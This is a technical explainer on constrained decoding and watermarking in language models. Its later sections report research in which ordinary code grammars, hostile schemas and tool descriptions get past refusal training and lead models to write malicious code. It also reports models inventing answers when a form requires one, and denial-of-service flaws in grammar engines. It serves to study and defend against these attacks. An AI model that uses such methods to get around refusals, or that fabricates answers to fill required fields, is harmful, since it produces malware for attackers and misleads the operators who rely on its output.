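Constrained decoding limits the model to tokens that keep the output valid, so it forces a token only where the required format leaves a single option. Developers use it because models often break a format when they are only instructed to follow it. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, the best performer in its tests, produced unreadable JSON in 8% of cases and JSON that violated the requested schema in 13%. Constrained decoding prevents these errors in every output that finishes, but it can also make the decoder pick content that the model gave very little probability.

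### From a schema to a mask

Suppose a shop's software asks a model whether a product contains nuts and needs the reply as a JSON object with one field, "answer", whose value is "yes" or "no". A JSON schema is a description of the permitted fields and values. The decoder enforces it as follows:

1. Before generation starts, the software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output. With fixed spacing, only `{"answer": "yes"}` and `{"answer": "no"}` are valid here.
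2. It turns the grammar into an automaton, a network of states in which each state determines which characters may come next. Formats with unlimited nesting also need a stack that records which brackets are still open.
3. After each new token, a parser moves through the automaton to the state that matches the text so far.
4. The software works out which tokens in the vocabulary can follow. Tokens do not line up neatly with the parts of a grammar. In an example from Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, a single token contains both the parenthesis that ends one part and the brace that starts the next.
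5. The decoder masks all other tokens, and softmax divides the whole probability among the allowed ones in proportion to their original shares.

If $s$ is the text so far and $p(v \mid s)$ is the model's probability for an allowed token $v$, the masked probability is

$$q(v \mid s) = \frac{p(v \mid s)}{\alpha(s)}, \qquad \alpha(s) = \sum_{w \text{ allowed}} p(w \mid s)$$

The denominator $\alpha(s)$ is the feasible mass, the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens before masking. Suppose the opening brace is the only allowed token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.02 because it would normally start with a word like "Ok". The feasible mass is then 0.02, and the mask raises the brace's probability to 1.

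*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that two grammars that allow exactly the same outputs always produce the same masks. Rewriting a grammar without changing the outputs it allows can therefore change the decoder's speed, but it cannot remove any of the distortions described below.

### Masking one token at a time

A mask guarantees that the text so far can still become a valid output, but it does not preserve the model's preferences among valid outputs. To preserve them, a decoder would have to consider all the complete outputs the model could write, discard the invalid ones and rescale the rest by a common factor:

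$$p(x \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p(x)}{Z}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the model's probability for the complete output $x$, and $Z$ is the total probability of all valid outputs. If one valid output is twice as likely as another under the model, it stays twice as likely.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, show how much masking can distort a model's output probabilities. Suppose a model writes five binary digits and gives each of the 32 possible strings the same probability. The grammar accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1, for a total of 17 strings. Each would appear 1/17 of the time if masking preserved the model's relative probabilities. But the mask allows either digit at the first step, so the decoder picks 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask allows only zeros, so 00000 makes up half of all outputs.

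The reason is that masking divides an output's probability by the feasible mass at every step on the way to it:

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_n}$$

For 00000, the feasible mass is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, for a product of 1/16. Dividing the string's original probability of 1/32 by 1/16 gives its probability under masking, 1/2. For strings that start with 1, the mask removes nothing, so each keeps its original probability of 1/32. Masking therefore raises an output's probability most when the model was least likely to stay within the format along the way.

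To correct this, the decoder needs to know how likely each prefix is to end validly. Let $h(s)$ be the probability that the model, writing freely from the text $s$, would produce a valid output. The ideal probability of the next token is then

$$p(v \mid s, \text{valid}) = p(v \mid s)\,\frac{h(sv)}{h(s)}$$

where $sv$ is the text with $v$ added. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses the name expected future grammaticality for $h$. Alpay and Senturk identify the formula as a Doob h-transform, a standard way in probability theory to condition a random process on where it ends up. The table applies it to the first digit, where $h(s)$ is 17/32.

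| | First digit 0 | First digit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance of a valid ending, $h(sv)$ | 1/16 | 1 |
| Probability under masking | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ideal probability | 1/17 | 16/17 |

Masking gives the ideal probabilities at a given step only if every allowed token has the same chance of a valid ending. Alpay and Senturk also prove that the divergence from the ideal at one step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest of these chances to the smallest. In the example, this limit is $\ln 16$, about 2.8 nats, and the actual divergence is 0.75 nats. The exact correction is rarely practical because computing $h$ requires summing the probabilities of all valid continuations. Speculative decoding does not avoid masking's bias. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to decoders that check a draft model's tokens against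 a grammar.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li et al., 2025) gives an example from programming. A model has to complete a line of code that computes the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of the programming library PyTorch. It assigns a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which this version no longer has, 19.21% to the replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which computes something else. A mask that allows only existing functions lets the decoder start with `matrix`, because `matrix_power` starts that way too. After `matrix_`, the model assigns 99.59% to `rank`, but the mask forbids it, so the decoder has to continue with something else. This raises the probability of `matrix_power` from 0.20% to 57.70%, while the correct function gets about 20%.

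A masked output can also fail to end. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard masks allow a token if any valid completion exists, however long. A decoder could keep writing valid opening braces until it reaches the token limit with an unfinished object. It could also write endless whitespace, because JSON allows any number of spaces and line breaks between its elements. If the mask forbids the model's preferred word, a line break may be the most likely token left, and after several line breaks another becomes even more likely. How often this happens is unclear, but a grammar that limits whitespace prevents it. Dang and colleagues propose a more general fix for formats that a finite automaton can describe. Their mask also counts the remaining tokens and blocks any token that would leave too few to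 finish.

### Forced guesses

A mask can hide a model's uncertainty just as a large logit bias on "yes" and "no" can. Suppose the shop's model gives "unknown" a probability of 95%, "yes" 4% and "no" 1% at the answer field. If the mask allows only "yes" and "no", the feasible mass is 0.05, so the mask raises "yes" to 80%. If the interface reports probabilities after masking, the shop sees a fairly confident "yes".

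Better sampling would not help here, because the schema excludes the model's most likely answer. If both answers are single tokens and the output is equally likely to end correctly after each, the ideal distribution also gives "yes" 80%, since it includes only outputs that say "yes" or "no".

The divergence between the masked and unmasked probabilities at one step is $\ln(1/\alpha)$, as for any truncation. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) adds this up over a whole output and calls the total a "projection tax". For the forced "yes" it is $\ln 20$, or about 3 nats, and all of it comes from the schema. In the example with binary digits, the average total is 1.39 nats. Ideal sampling would still diverge by 0.63 nats, because the grammar excludes 15 of the 32 strings, and masking's bias adds the remaining 0.75 or so. The total therefore measures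 the distance from the unconstrained model, and a large value does not show that masking distorted the relative probabilities of the valid outputs.

An operator could catch some forced guesses by recording how much probability the model gave to the allowed tokens at the answer field. A low value suggests a forced guess but doesn't prove one, because the model may have given most of its probability to "Yes" with a capital letter or to the first word of an explanation.

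*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how often models invent answers when a form requires one. Usman showed 13 models social media posts with the number of likes and replies, but not the replies themselves, and asked how people were reacting. Any description of the reaction was therefore invented. The table gives the share of invented answers for six of the models, mostly from 40 trials per format.

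| Model | Prose | JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

In these tests, Usman requested the JSON format in the prompt but did not enforce it with a mask. GPT-5.5 could have answered in prose but filled in the form every time, so a required field can lead a model to guess even when the decoder does not enforce the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the format in all 40 trials and explained why it could not fill in the fields. A mask would have prevented that response, just as it can prevent a refusal.

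Usman also enforced the schema on five open models, which then invented answers in 98% to 100% of cases. But they had already done so in 82% to 100% of cases in prose, so the rate had little room to rise under the mask. Models may also leave an escape option unused. When the grammar allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, the five models never chose it for the three fields that described the reaction, in about 200 outputs. They chose it 12 times for a fourth field, which asked how controversial the post was. In the shop example, adding "unknown" to the schema helps only if the model gives it a substantial probability.

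The type of field also affects whether a model invents an answer. Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed, and required it to state the customer's mood and quote the customer. It picked a mood from the fixed list in all 20 trials but never invented a quotation, because it could write in the text field that no quote was available. A required field with a fixed list of values should therefore include a value for missing evidence, and the operator should test whether the model uses it.

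### Do formats harm reasoning?

A format can also lower a model's accuracy on questions it could otherwise answer. *Let Me Speak Freely?*, a 2024 paper by Tam and colleagues, reported that models reason less accurately when they must produce structured output. Follow-up work disputed the size of the effect, according to Usman's summary of the debate. Two studies from 2026 tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, and reached opposite conclusions.

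*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on competition math, graduate science questions and logic puzzles, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and turning on the mask with the same prompt lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it without a mask. Judging by these results, a better mask can recover only a small part of the lost accuracy.

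Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the mask. They tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the math benchmark MATH-500. Describing the JSON schema in the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and enforcing it with the mask lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 28 points. The 7-billion-parameter model, for instance, scored 71.4% with a plain prompt, 71.2% with the schema in the prompt and 43.6% with the mask added.

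The design of the schema could explain much of the disagreement. The example schema in Reddy and colleagues' paper has a single field, for the final answer. Without a mask, a model can break the requested format and work through the problem first, but with a mask it has to answer at once. In one of their examples, a model solving 3(2x − 1) = 81 under the mask answers 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14. Lee and colleagues describe models that have to fit both their reasoning and the required structure into the same output, so their masks probably left more room for reasoning.

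Lee and colleagues' other results support this explanation. Models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they answered freely and then reformatted their answers, or when they reasoned in a separate phase before giving the formatted answer. Asking Qwen3-32B for a LaTeX document lowered the judged quality of its writing by 6.8 points, but by only 0.5 when it wrote the text first and then converted it.

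Newer commercial models seem to lose little accuracy when they have to answer in a set format. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did about as well or better when asked for a format that wasn't enforced, and that enforcing JSON also left their accuracy about the same or higher. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59.4 points on math when a grammar enforced XML, so good results in JSON don't always carry over to other formats.

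*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored about 89% whether or not it had to write JSON. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests, lost as much as 36 points here. The paper's explanation is that following a format uses up capacity that a model needs when a task is near the limit of its ability. The conflicting results for Haiku suggest that the task and the exact schema matter at least as much as the model, so developers have good reason to test their own schemas. Putting a free-text field for reasoning before the answer field is an easy first change to try.

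### Ways to reduce the distortion

Some remedies bring masked sampling closer to the ideal distribution, some give the model room to reason, and others change its weights. None of them changes the schema, so none would add the "unknown" option that the shop's schema left out.

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, in which the model generates without constraints and the software discards outputs until one is valid. This samples exactly from the ideal distribution but takes $1/Z$ attempts on average. The binary strings need about two attempts and the shop's question 20, but a long output in a strict format needs far too many. A method called ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures) instead starts by treating every allowed prefix as certain to end validly, then lowers these estimates as samples run into tokens the grammar forbids. According to *Constrained Sampling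 for Language Models Should Be Easy*, ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to approach the ideal distribution.

Sequential Monte Carlo methods write several outputs in parallel under the mask. At each step, they multiply an output's weight by the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens, which offsets masking's division by that total. They then copy outputs with high weights and drop those with low weights. With enough parallel outputs, the results approach the ideal distribution, but each output needs its own run of the model. Dang and colleagues reduce the number needed by training a small statistical model to imitate the language model and estimate which tokens are likely to lead to a valid ending.

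Özgü and colleagues move nearly all of this work to a one-time training step. Their method, SHIM, collects 1,000 outputs from the model without a mask and records whether each one is valid. A simple classifier then learns to predict validity from the parser's current state and the next token. During generation, the decoder adds the logarithm of the predicted probability to the token's logit, so the correction works like a logit bias that changes at every step.

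AdapTrack lets the decoder go back and change tokens it has already written. In the PyTorch example, once the mask rules out `rank`, the correct probability of starting with `matrix` falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. The decoder therefore keeps `matrix` with a probability of about 0.9%, the ratio of the two numbers. Otherwise it picks a different opening, which usually leads to `linalg.matrix_rank`.

In Reddy and colleagues' method, the model first writes an unconstrained draft, then produces the structured output under a mask with the draft in its context. The method does not try to reproduce the ideal distribution, but when the draft already contains the answer, the model gives more probability to the required braces and field names, so the mask removes less probability. The second step can use a smaller model, since it mostly involves copying and formatting.

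*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains the model itself. The model generates practice outputs under the mask, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them in two ways. The first score is the output's probability given the input, computed without the mask. The second measures how well the copy can reconstruct the input from the output, which penalizes valid but uninformative answers. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely, without human-written examples.

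The table compares each method with ordinary masking. The divergences are averages over the 14 small grammars on which Özgü and colleagues tested both ASAp and SHIM.

| Method | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | Divergence from the ideal rises from 0.165 to 0.351 nats | 16.6 seconds per output instead of 3.0 |
| SHIM, simple classifier | Divergence falls from 0.165 to 0.038 nats | 1,000 sample outputs and up to five minutes of training per grammar, then 2.5 seconds per output |
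| AdapTrack, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | Correct function calls in real code rise from 35.6% to 49.3% | 20% to 60% more model calls on average in a related test |
| Draft first, six models | Average score on four tasks rises from 32.9% to 43.5% | A complete draft before each output |
| GrammarRL, three Llama models | Average gain of 9.8 points on three tasks | New training for each grammar, but no extra cost per output |

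These results are not directly comparable, and most come from tests that suit the method being tested. Özgü and colleagues measured how close SHIM comes to the ideal distribution but not whether its outputs were correct. Of four database queries, SHIM did worse than masking on the only one that combined two tables. The limit of 100 samples also put ASAp at a disadvantage, though ASAp needed about 84 minutes to produce a single output on the full database grammar.

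AdapTrack's tests on function calls used functions whose names had changed between versions of a library, where masking is most likely to go wrong. On general programming tasks, AdapTrack beat masking with greedy decoding by at most about five points. Much of the benefit of drafting first probably comes from letting the model reason before it answers, which a schema with a field for reasoning might allow with less computation.

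Matching the ideal distribution more closely does not guarantee better answers, because that distribution keeps the model's mistakes along with its preferences. When Tuccio and colleagues had a small model translate English into written sign-language notation, two sampling methods with ten parallel outputs scored 30.2 and 23.6 on a translation measure, lower than greedy masking's 33.9. Both sampling methods also weighted outputs by other criteria, so these scores don't isolate the effect of matching the ideal distribution.

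Training avoids extra computation at generation time, but beam search without this training can score higher. On a task of finding names in text, an 8-billion-parameter model without the training scored 85.7 with beam search, compared with 78.7 for the trained model with greedy decoding, though beam search generated about three times as much text. Training also changes the model's own probabilities, so its effects, unlike those of a mask, may remain when the operator switches the grammar off.

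## Grammars that leave no way to refuse

A mask that keeps a model from answering "unknown" can also keep it from refusing. Let $R$ be the set of answers that count as refusals and $L$ the set of outputs that the grammar accepts. If no answer belongs to both sets, then

$$q(R) = \sum_{x \in R} q(x) = 0$$

because masking gives every output outside $L$ a probability of zero. Nothing in this equation depends on training. A model that would normally refuse 99.99% of the time and a model that never refuses behave alike here, since neither can refuse at all.

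When a grammar blocks refusals, the output depends on the small probabilities that the model gave to valid outputs. Suppose that, when someone asks for malware, a model gives 99.9% probability to refusals in prose, 0.08% to malicious code and 0.02% to harmless code. If the grammar accepts only code and the decoder preserves the model's relative probabilities, 80% of the outputs will be malicious. Further training might raise the probability of refusals to 99.99% and make both kinds of code ten times less likely, but 80% of the outputs would still be malicious.

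Few grammars exclude refusals as completely as the equation assumes. A model can still refuse in a schema's free-text field or in a code comment. But models have probably seen few refusals in such places during training, and the software that reads the output may ignore any refusal written there.

### Ordinary and hostile grammars

Ordinary grammars exclude refusals by accident. A developer who wants code that parses applies the standard Python grammar, and a shop that needs a yes-or-no answer allows only those two words. These grammars contain nothing harmful, so any harm must come from the request and what the model knows.

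A hostile grammar itself contains harmful content. Where the grammar allows only one continuation, the decoder writes the attacker's words into the answer, and the model continues from them as it would from a prefill. Someone inspecting the grammar might find this content, but a person with bad intentions can also use the grammar of Python, which contains nothing harmful.

### Malicious code under a Python grammar

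Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, measured the effect of ordinary code grammars on ten models. They ran Llama 3 8B and four Qwen2.5 models themselves, and used GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B and two MiniMax models through commercial services. The requests, 182 from RMCBench and 320 from MalwareBench, asked for malicious code without jailbreak tricks.

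Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the answers. It counted an attack as successful if the answer carried out at least part of the malicious request. A stricter measure, the malicious rate, counted only code that would do what was requested. The table gives averages over both benchmarks and three runs.

| | Attack success, no grammar | Attack success, Python grammar | Malicious rate, no grammar | Malicious rate, Python grammar |
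|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five local models | 54.9% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| Five hosted models | 22.0% | 67.4% | 11.0% | 36.6% |

The hosted models are the better test, because the local ones already complied with more than half of the requests. MiniMax-M2.7 had the largest jump, from 20% to 83%. The best of six other jailbreak methods raised the average by about 16 points on local models and 18 on hosted ones. One of the six, which builds a special grammar for each request, reached only about 30% on local models and 28% on hosted ones, so the ordinary grammar was far more effective than the tailored ones in this test.

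Getting code out of a model is easier than getting malware that works. On Llama 3 8B, the grammar raised attack success from 54.5% to 66.7%, while the malicious rate fell from 35.2% to 32.9%. Even the malicious rate is an estimate, because the judge read the programs without running them. On a sample of 100 answers, human reviewers agreed with the judge 87% of the time on attack success and 85% on the malicious rate. Refusals in words are easy to recognize, so most of the disagreements were probably about code, and the judge may be less reliable on answers written under a grammar. Still, errors of that size can hardly explain a rise of 45 points.

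GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini resisted better than the other hosted models, with attack success rates of 50% to 55%. They often gave a harmless answer, a placeholder statement that does nothing. When Zhang and colleagues removed that statement from the grammar, the attack success rate for GPT-5 on RMCBench rose from 55.5% to 70.3%.

### Why refusal training did so little

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to safety training that teaches models to refuse in words but not what to do when they can only write code. To test this, they gave three models ordinary refusal training, with refusals in words as the preferred answers and harmful code as the rejected ones. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate of harmful answers then fell from 28.4% to 5.4% without a grammar, but only from 83.1% to 77.4% with the grammar.

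A likely reason is that training can make harmful code rare without changing the code the model would write. If every harmful answer takes the form of code, then

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{code})\,P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{code})$$

Training can shrink this product just by lowering the probability that the model answers in code, which takes little more than a change to the opening tokens. The grammar then raises that probability to 1. Assuming the grammar doesn't change the probability that such code is harmful, the figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B imply that training cut the probability of answering in code from about 34% to 7%, but the probability that the code is harmful only from 83% to 77%. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens.

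Refusal training helped the other two models more. With the grammar in place, it lowered attack success from 84.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 66.7% to 46.6% for Llama 3 8B. The training evidently had some effect on the code itself, though both models still complied with nearly half of the requests.

### CodeShield

Zhang and colleagues' defense, CodeShield, teaches models a fallback for when refusals in words are impossible. It trains them toward the order

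$$\text{refusal in words} \succ \text{harmless code} \succ \text{harmful code}$$

so that a model still prefers to refuse when it can, and otherwise writes code that has nothing to do with the request. The harmless code consists of random snippets from a public collection of programming tasks. Their variety matters, because a model that learned one standard harmless program would be as easy to corner as GPT-5 with its placeholder.

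The training method is direct preference optimization, which works on pairs of answers. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

$p_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The loss falls as the model makes $y^+$ more likely relative to $y^-$ than the copy does.

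Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 malicious requests. For each, they took a written refusal, a harmful program the model had produced under the grammar, and five harmless snippets. They used each snippet in two pairs, as the rejected answer against the refusal and as the preferred answer against the harmful program. The second kind of pair lowers the probability of harmful code relative to other code, which is what matters once a grammar has excluded the refusals. The researchers also trained the models on 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve their skills.

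The table shows attack success without and with the Python grammar. It also shows the share of ordinary coding problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks.

| Model | Version | No grammar | Python grammar | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Original | 28.4% | 83.1% | 68.6% |
| | Refusal training | 5.4% | 77.4% | 65.4% |
| | CodeShield | 2.1% | 5.6% | 66.9% |
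| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 71.9% | 84.3% | 49.3% |
| | Refusal training | 34.3% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| | CodeShield | 22.6% | 5.6% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 54.5% | 66.7% | 53.7% |
| | Refusal training | 9.5% | 46.6% | 45.2% |
| | CodeShield | 4.8% | 7.9% | 46.9% |

Llama 3 8B had the largest drop, losing nearly 7 points on coding. Refusal training lowered its score slightly more, so the harmless snippets probably didn't cause the drop. Qwen2.5-7B improved overall, although its HumanEval score fell by 3 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra coding tasks.

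They also let another model revise the grammar up to ten times per request to rule out the harmless code. The attack success rate stayed between 4.4% and 12.6%. This result is encouraging, but the test counted only the last round's response, and a real attacker would keep a harmful program from any round. The experiments also did not test hostile grammars, which can force harmful text directly.

With CodeShield, a security engineer whose legitimate request looks malicious would get an unrelated program without an explanation, and an automated system might run it. The coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP contain ordinary exercises, so they don't measure how often this would happen.

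### A separate channel for refusals

A service can avoid this confusion by keeping refusals outside the schema. In effect, the decoder then accepts either a valid object or a refusal, so the mask does not remove the model's probability of refusing. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, describes a separate refusal value that lets a developer's software detect that the model declined. The company's current guide, *Structured outputs*, explains that refusals are kept separate because they do not necessarily fit the developer's schema.

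Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives refusals precedence over the schema and marks them with their own stop reason, a code that shows why the output ended. Grammars also do not apply to Claude's thinking, so the model can still reason freely about whether to help. But a refusal arrives as a successful response, and Anthropic warns that developers who monitor only error rates will not notice it. Harmless schemas can also trigger refusals. A field that asks for step-by-step reasoning, which may help a model's accuracy, can lead Claude to refuse, and Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

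These channels do not cover every way of imposing a format. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that customer-written grammars apply to the text the model sends to a custom tool. By default the model decides whether to call a tool, so it can decline in an ordinary reply, but a developer can remove that choice by requiring a call. On an open model, whoever runs the software decides whether a refusal channel exists, so the channel prevents accidents but does not stop a determined attacker. Only defenses in the weights, such as CodeShield, still work against that attacker, and fine-tuning might undo them.

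Constrained decoding can also guarantee a refusal. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) considers a system in which a separate guard model labels each request, and the decoder forces a refusal template whenever the label is "harmful". The paper proves that this system behaves exactly like a classifier that blocks requests. The system therefore repeats every mistake the guard makes, including refusing harmless requests that the guard labels "harmful".

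### Schemas with an option to decline

Developers can let a model decline by adding an "insufficient evidence" value to the schema or allowing a field to stay empty, but they often have to do so deliberately. OpenAI's strict mode for tools requires every field to be present, so a developer who wants an optional field has to allow an explicit null value. Anthropic limits the number of optional and multi-type fields and suggests making fields required when a schema is too complex. That advice could lead a developer to remove the options that let a model decline. Adding a value to a fixed list avoids Anthropic's limits.

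Prompt instructions are a poor substitute for a schema that lets the model decline to answer. When Usman told models not to infer people's reactions from missing replies, invented answers fell from 39% to 4% when models answered in prose. With a schema whose fields were all required, the same instruction changed nothing for four of six models, though each model had only ten trials. OpenAI advises developers to tell the model what to return when the input does not fit, such as empty values or a set sentence, but this works only if the schema accepts those outputs.

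In Usman's tests with untranscribed support calls, Claude Opus 4.8 returned a small JSON object with a status of insufficient data and a reason, instead of the requested fields. Software could parse that object, but it would fail a check against the schema. An enforced mask would have prevented this response, so a developer who wants it has to include such an object in the schema as an alternative.

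All of this evidence concerns missing information, so it doesn't show whether models would use the same options to refuse harmful requests. There is reason to doubt that they would, because most of the open models Usman tested ignored the option to decline even when they had no information to base an answer on.

### Reading the schema together with the prompt

A schema can weaken refusals even when the decoder still allows them. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same harmful requests in two settings. It refused 58% as a chatbot and 3% as an agent with tools. The schemas were tool descriptions in the model's input, so the drop came from those descriptions and not from a decoder mask.

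To find the cause, the researchers scored requests along a direction in the model's internal values associated with refusal. They then computed the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish the two. For Llama, this was 0.927 in the chatbot setting and 0.740 with the tool descriptions. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text with the same meaning raised it to 0.885. Keeping the schema format but replacing the words with nonsense gave only 0.776, so the format weakens the separation more than the content does. Pan and colleagues suggest that training to use tools teaches models to treat this format as a cue to act.

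Their safeguard, SafeKeep, first asks the model to judge the request alongside a plain-text version of the tool descriptions. If the request passes, the agent continues with the original schemas. Across four models, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. A version that ran the same check with the original schemas did worse, so safety checks seem to work better when the schema is in plain language.

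A filter that sees only the prompt cannot detect that a schema prevents the model from declining, or that the schema contains part of a harmful request. Simple checks may be enough to catch schemas that block refusal by accident. Usman proposes a tool that flags every required field limited to a fixed list with no option to decline, and recommends that the people who review prompts also review schemas. Hostile schemas are much harder to catch. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, CCS, November 2026) reports attack success rates above 94% on several leading models, and about 76% against a guard that examined the prompt and schema together.

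### Attacks on the grammar engine

A customer's grammar can also put the server at risk, because the server has to compile it before the model writes anything. Some grammars take enormous amounts of time or memory to compile, so an attacker can use them to block other people's requests, even if the model never produces harmful text.

Three published advisories describe such flaws in vLLM or in XGrammar, a library that vLLM uses to enforce formats. GitLab's *GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9* (2025) reports that attackers could abuse the memory in which XGrammar stores compiled grammars. *CVE-2025-58446* (2025), from the open-source vulnerability database OSV, reports that one version of XGrammar handled very large grammars so slowly that attackers could use them to deny service. The most serious of the three, OSV's *CVE-2026-55574* (July 2026), rates its flaw 8.7 out of 10 for severity. vLLM set no time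 limit on compiling text patterns supplied by users, and a single request could hang a worker process indefinitely, according to the security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution.

Updates fixed the XGrammar flaw with large grammars and the 2026 flaw in vLLM, but operators still need to limit what customers may submit. Anthropic rejects schemas that are too complex and stops compiling after 180 seconds, and OpenAI may return an error for a complicated grammar. An operator who inspects schemas for harmful content needs similar limits on the inspection, because the inspection code also processes whatever an attacker sends.

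## Text watermarks as a change to sampling

A text watermark is a change to the decoder that readers are not supposed to notice. It makes the model's word choices depend on a secret key, so someone who holds the key can later estimate whether the model wrote a passage. Google has used one in its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI announced theirs in 2026. The evidence is mixed on whether watermarking also affects a model's refusals.

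A watermark can change either the probabilities of the next token or the random draw that follows, according to the classification in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025). Both methods usually start with a hash, a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The decoder hashes a secret key together with the last few tokens, so the watermark's pattern changes as the text goes on.

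### Green lists

The first kind uses the hash to mark a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary as "green" and adds a bias $\delta$ to the logits of the green tokens, which multiplies their odds against the remaining tokens by $e^\delta$. This is a logit bias with a new list of tokens at every step. The best-known version, from 2023, goes by the initials KGW. Its detector counts the green tokens $s$ in a text of $T$ tokens and computes

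$$z = \frac{s - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.25, an unwatermarked passage of 200 tokens should have about 50 green ones. A passage of that length with 80 has a $z$-score of 4.9, which would almost never happen by chance.

The green list is chosen without regard to what the tokens mean. Suppose a model's answer to a harmful request opens with a refusal 90% of the time and with compliance 10% of the time, and $\delta$ is 2. The probability of compliance rises to 45% if only the compliant opening is green, and falls to 1.5% if only the refusal is green. The two cases are equally common, but an unlikely token has more room to rise than to fall, so compliance averaged over all possible green lists rises from 10% to 15%.

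### Keyed random numbers

The second kind leaves the logits alone and replaces the random draw. In a scheme that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the hash gives each token a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1, and the decoder picks the token with the highest value of

$$\log p_i - \log(-\log r_i)$$

The second term follows a Gumbel distribution, which gives the scheme its name. The token with the highest value is also the one with the largest $r_i^{1/p_i}$, so a likely token can be chosen with a middling random number, while an unlikely one needs a number close to 1. Suppose the refusal has a probability of 90% and a random number of 0.5, and the compliant opening has a probability of 10% and a random number of 0.9. Their scores are 0.46 and 0.35, so the model refuses. If the compliant opening's number is 0.95 instead, its score is 0.60 and it is chosen. Over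 all possible random numbers, each token is chosen with exactly its probability $p_i$. The detector recomputes the numbers and checks whether those of the chosen tokens are unusually high.

Google's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) present in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, replaces the draw with a knockout tournament. The hash gives every token a score of 0 or 1 for each round. The decoder draws candidates from the model's probabilities and pairs them at random. In each pair it keeps the one with the higher score, or picks either at random if the scores are equal. The winners meet in the next round until one token is left. It follows that one round changes the probabilities to

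$$p'_i = p_i\left(1 + g_i - \sum_j p_j g_j\right)$$

where $g_i$ is the token's score in that round. The researchers generally used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that length would need more than a billion candidates, but software can apply the formula 30 times instead. On Google's open model Gemma 7B, this slowed generation by 0.57%. A stronger setting puts more than two candidates in each match, which makes the watermark easier to detect but distorts the model's probabilities.

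All these schemes operate after temperature and truncation. The draw-based ones work only when more than one token could be drawn, so they have no effect under greedy decoding or where a grammar allows only one token.

### What "distortion-free" promises

A watermark is distortion-free if, for every prompt $x$ and every complete answer $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_k\left[P(y \mid x, k)\right] = P(y \mid x)$$

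The left-hand side is the probability of the answer with the watermark, averaged over all keys $k$, and the right-hand side is its probability without the watermark. The table applies this to the model that complies 10% of the time.

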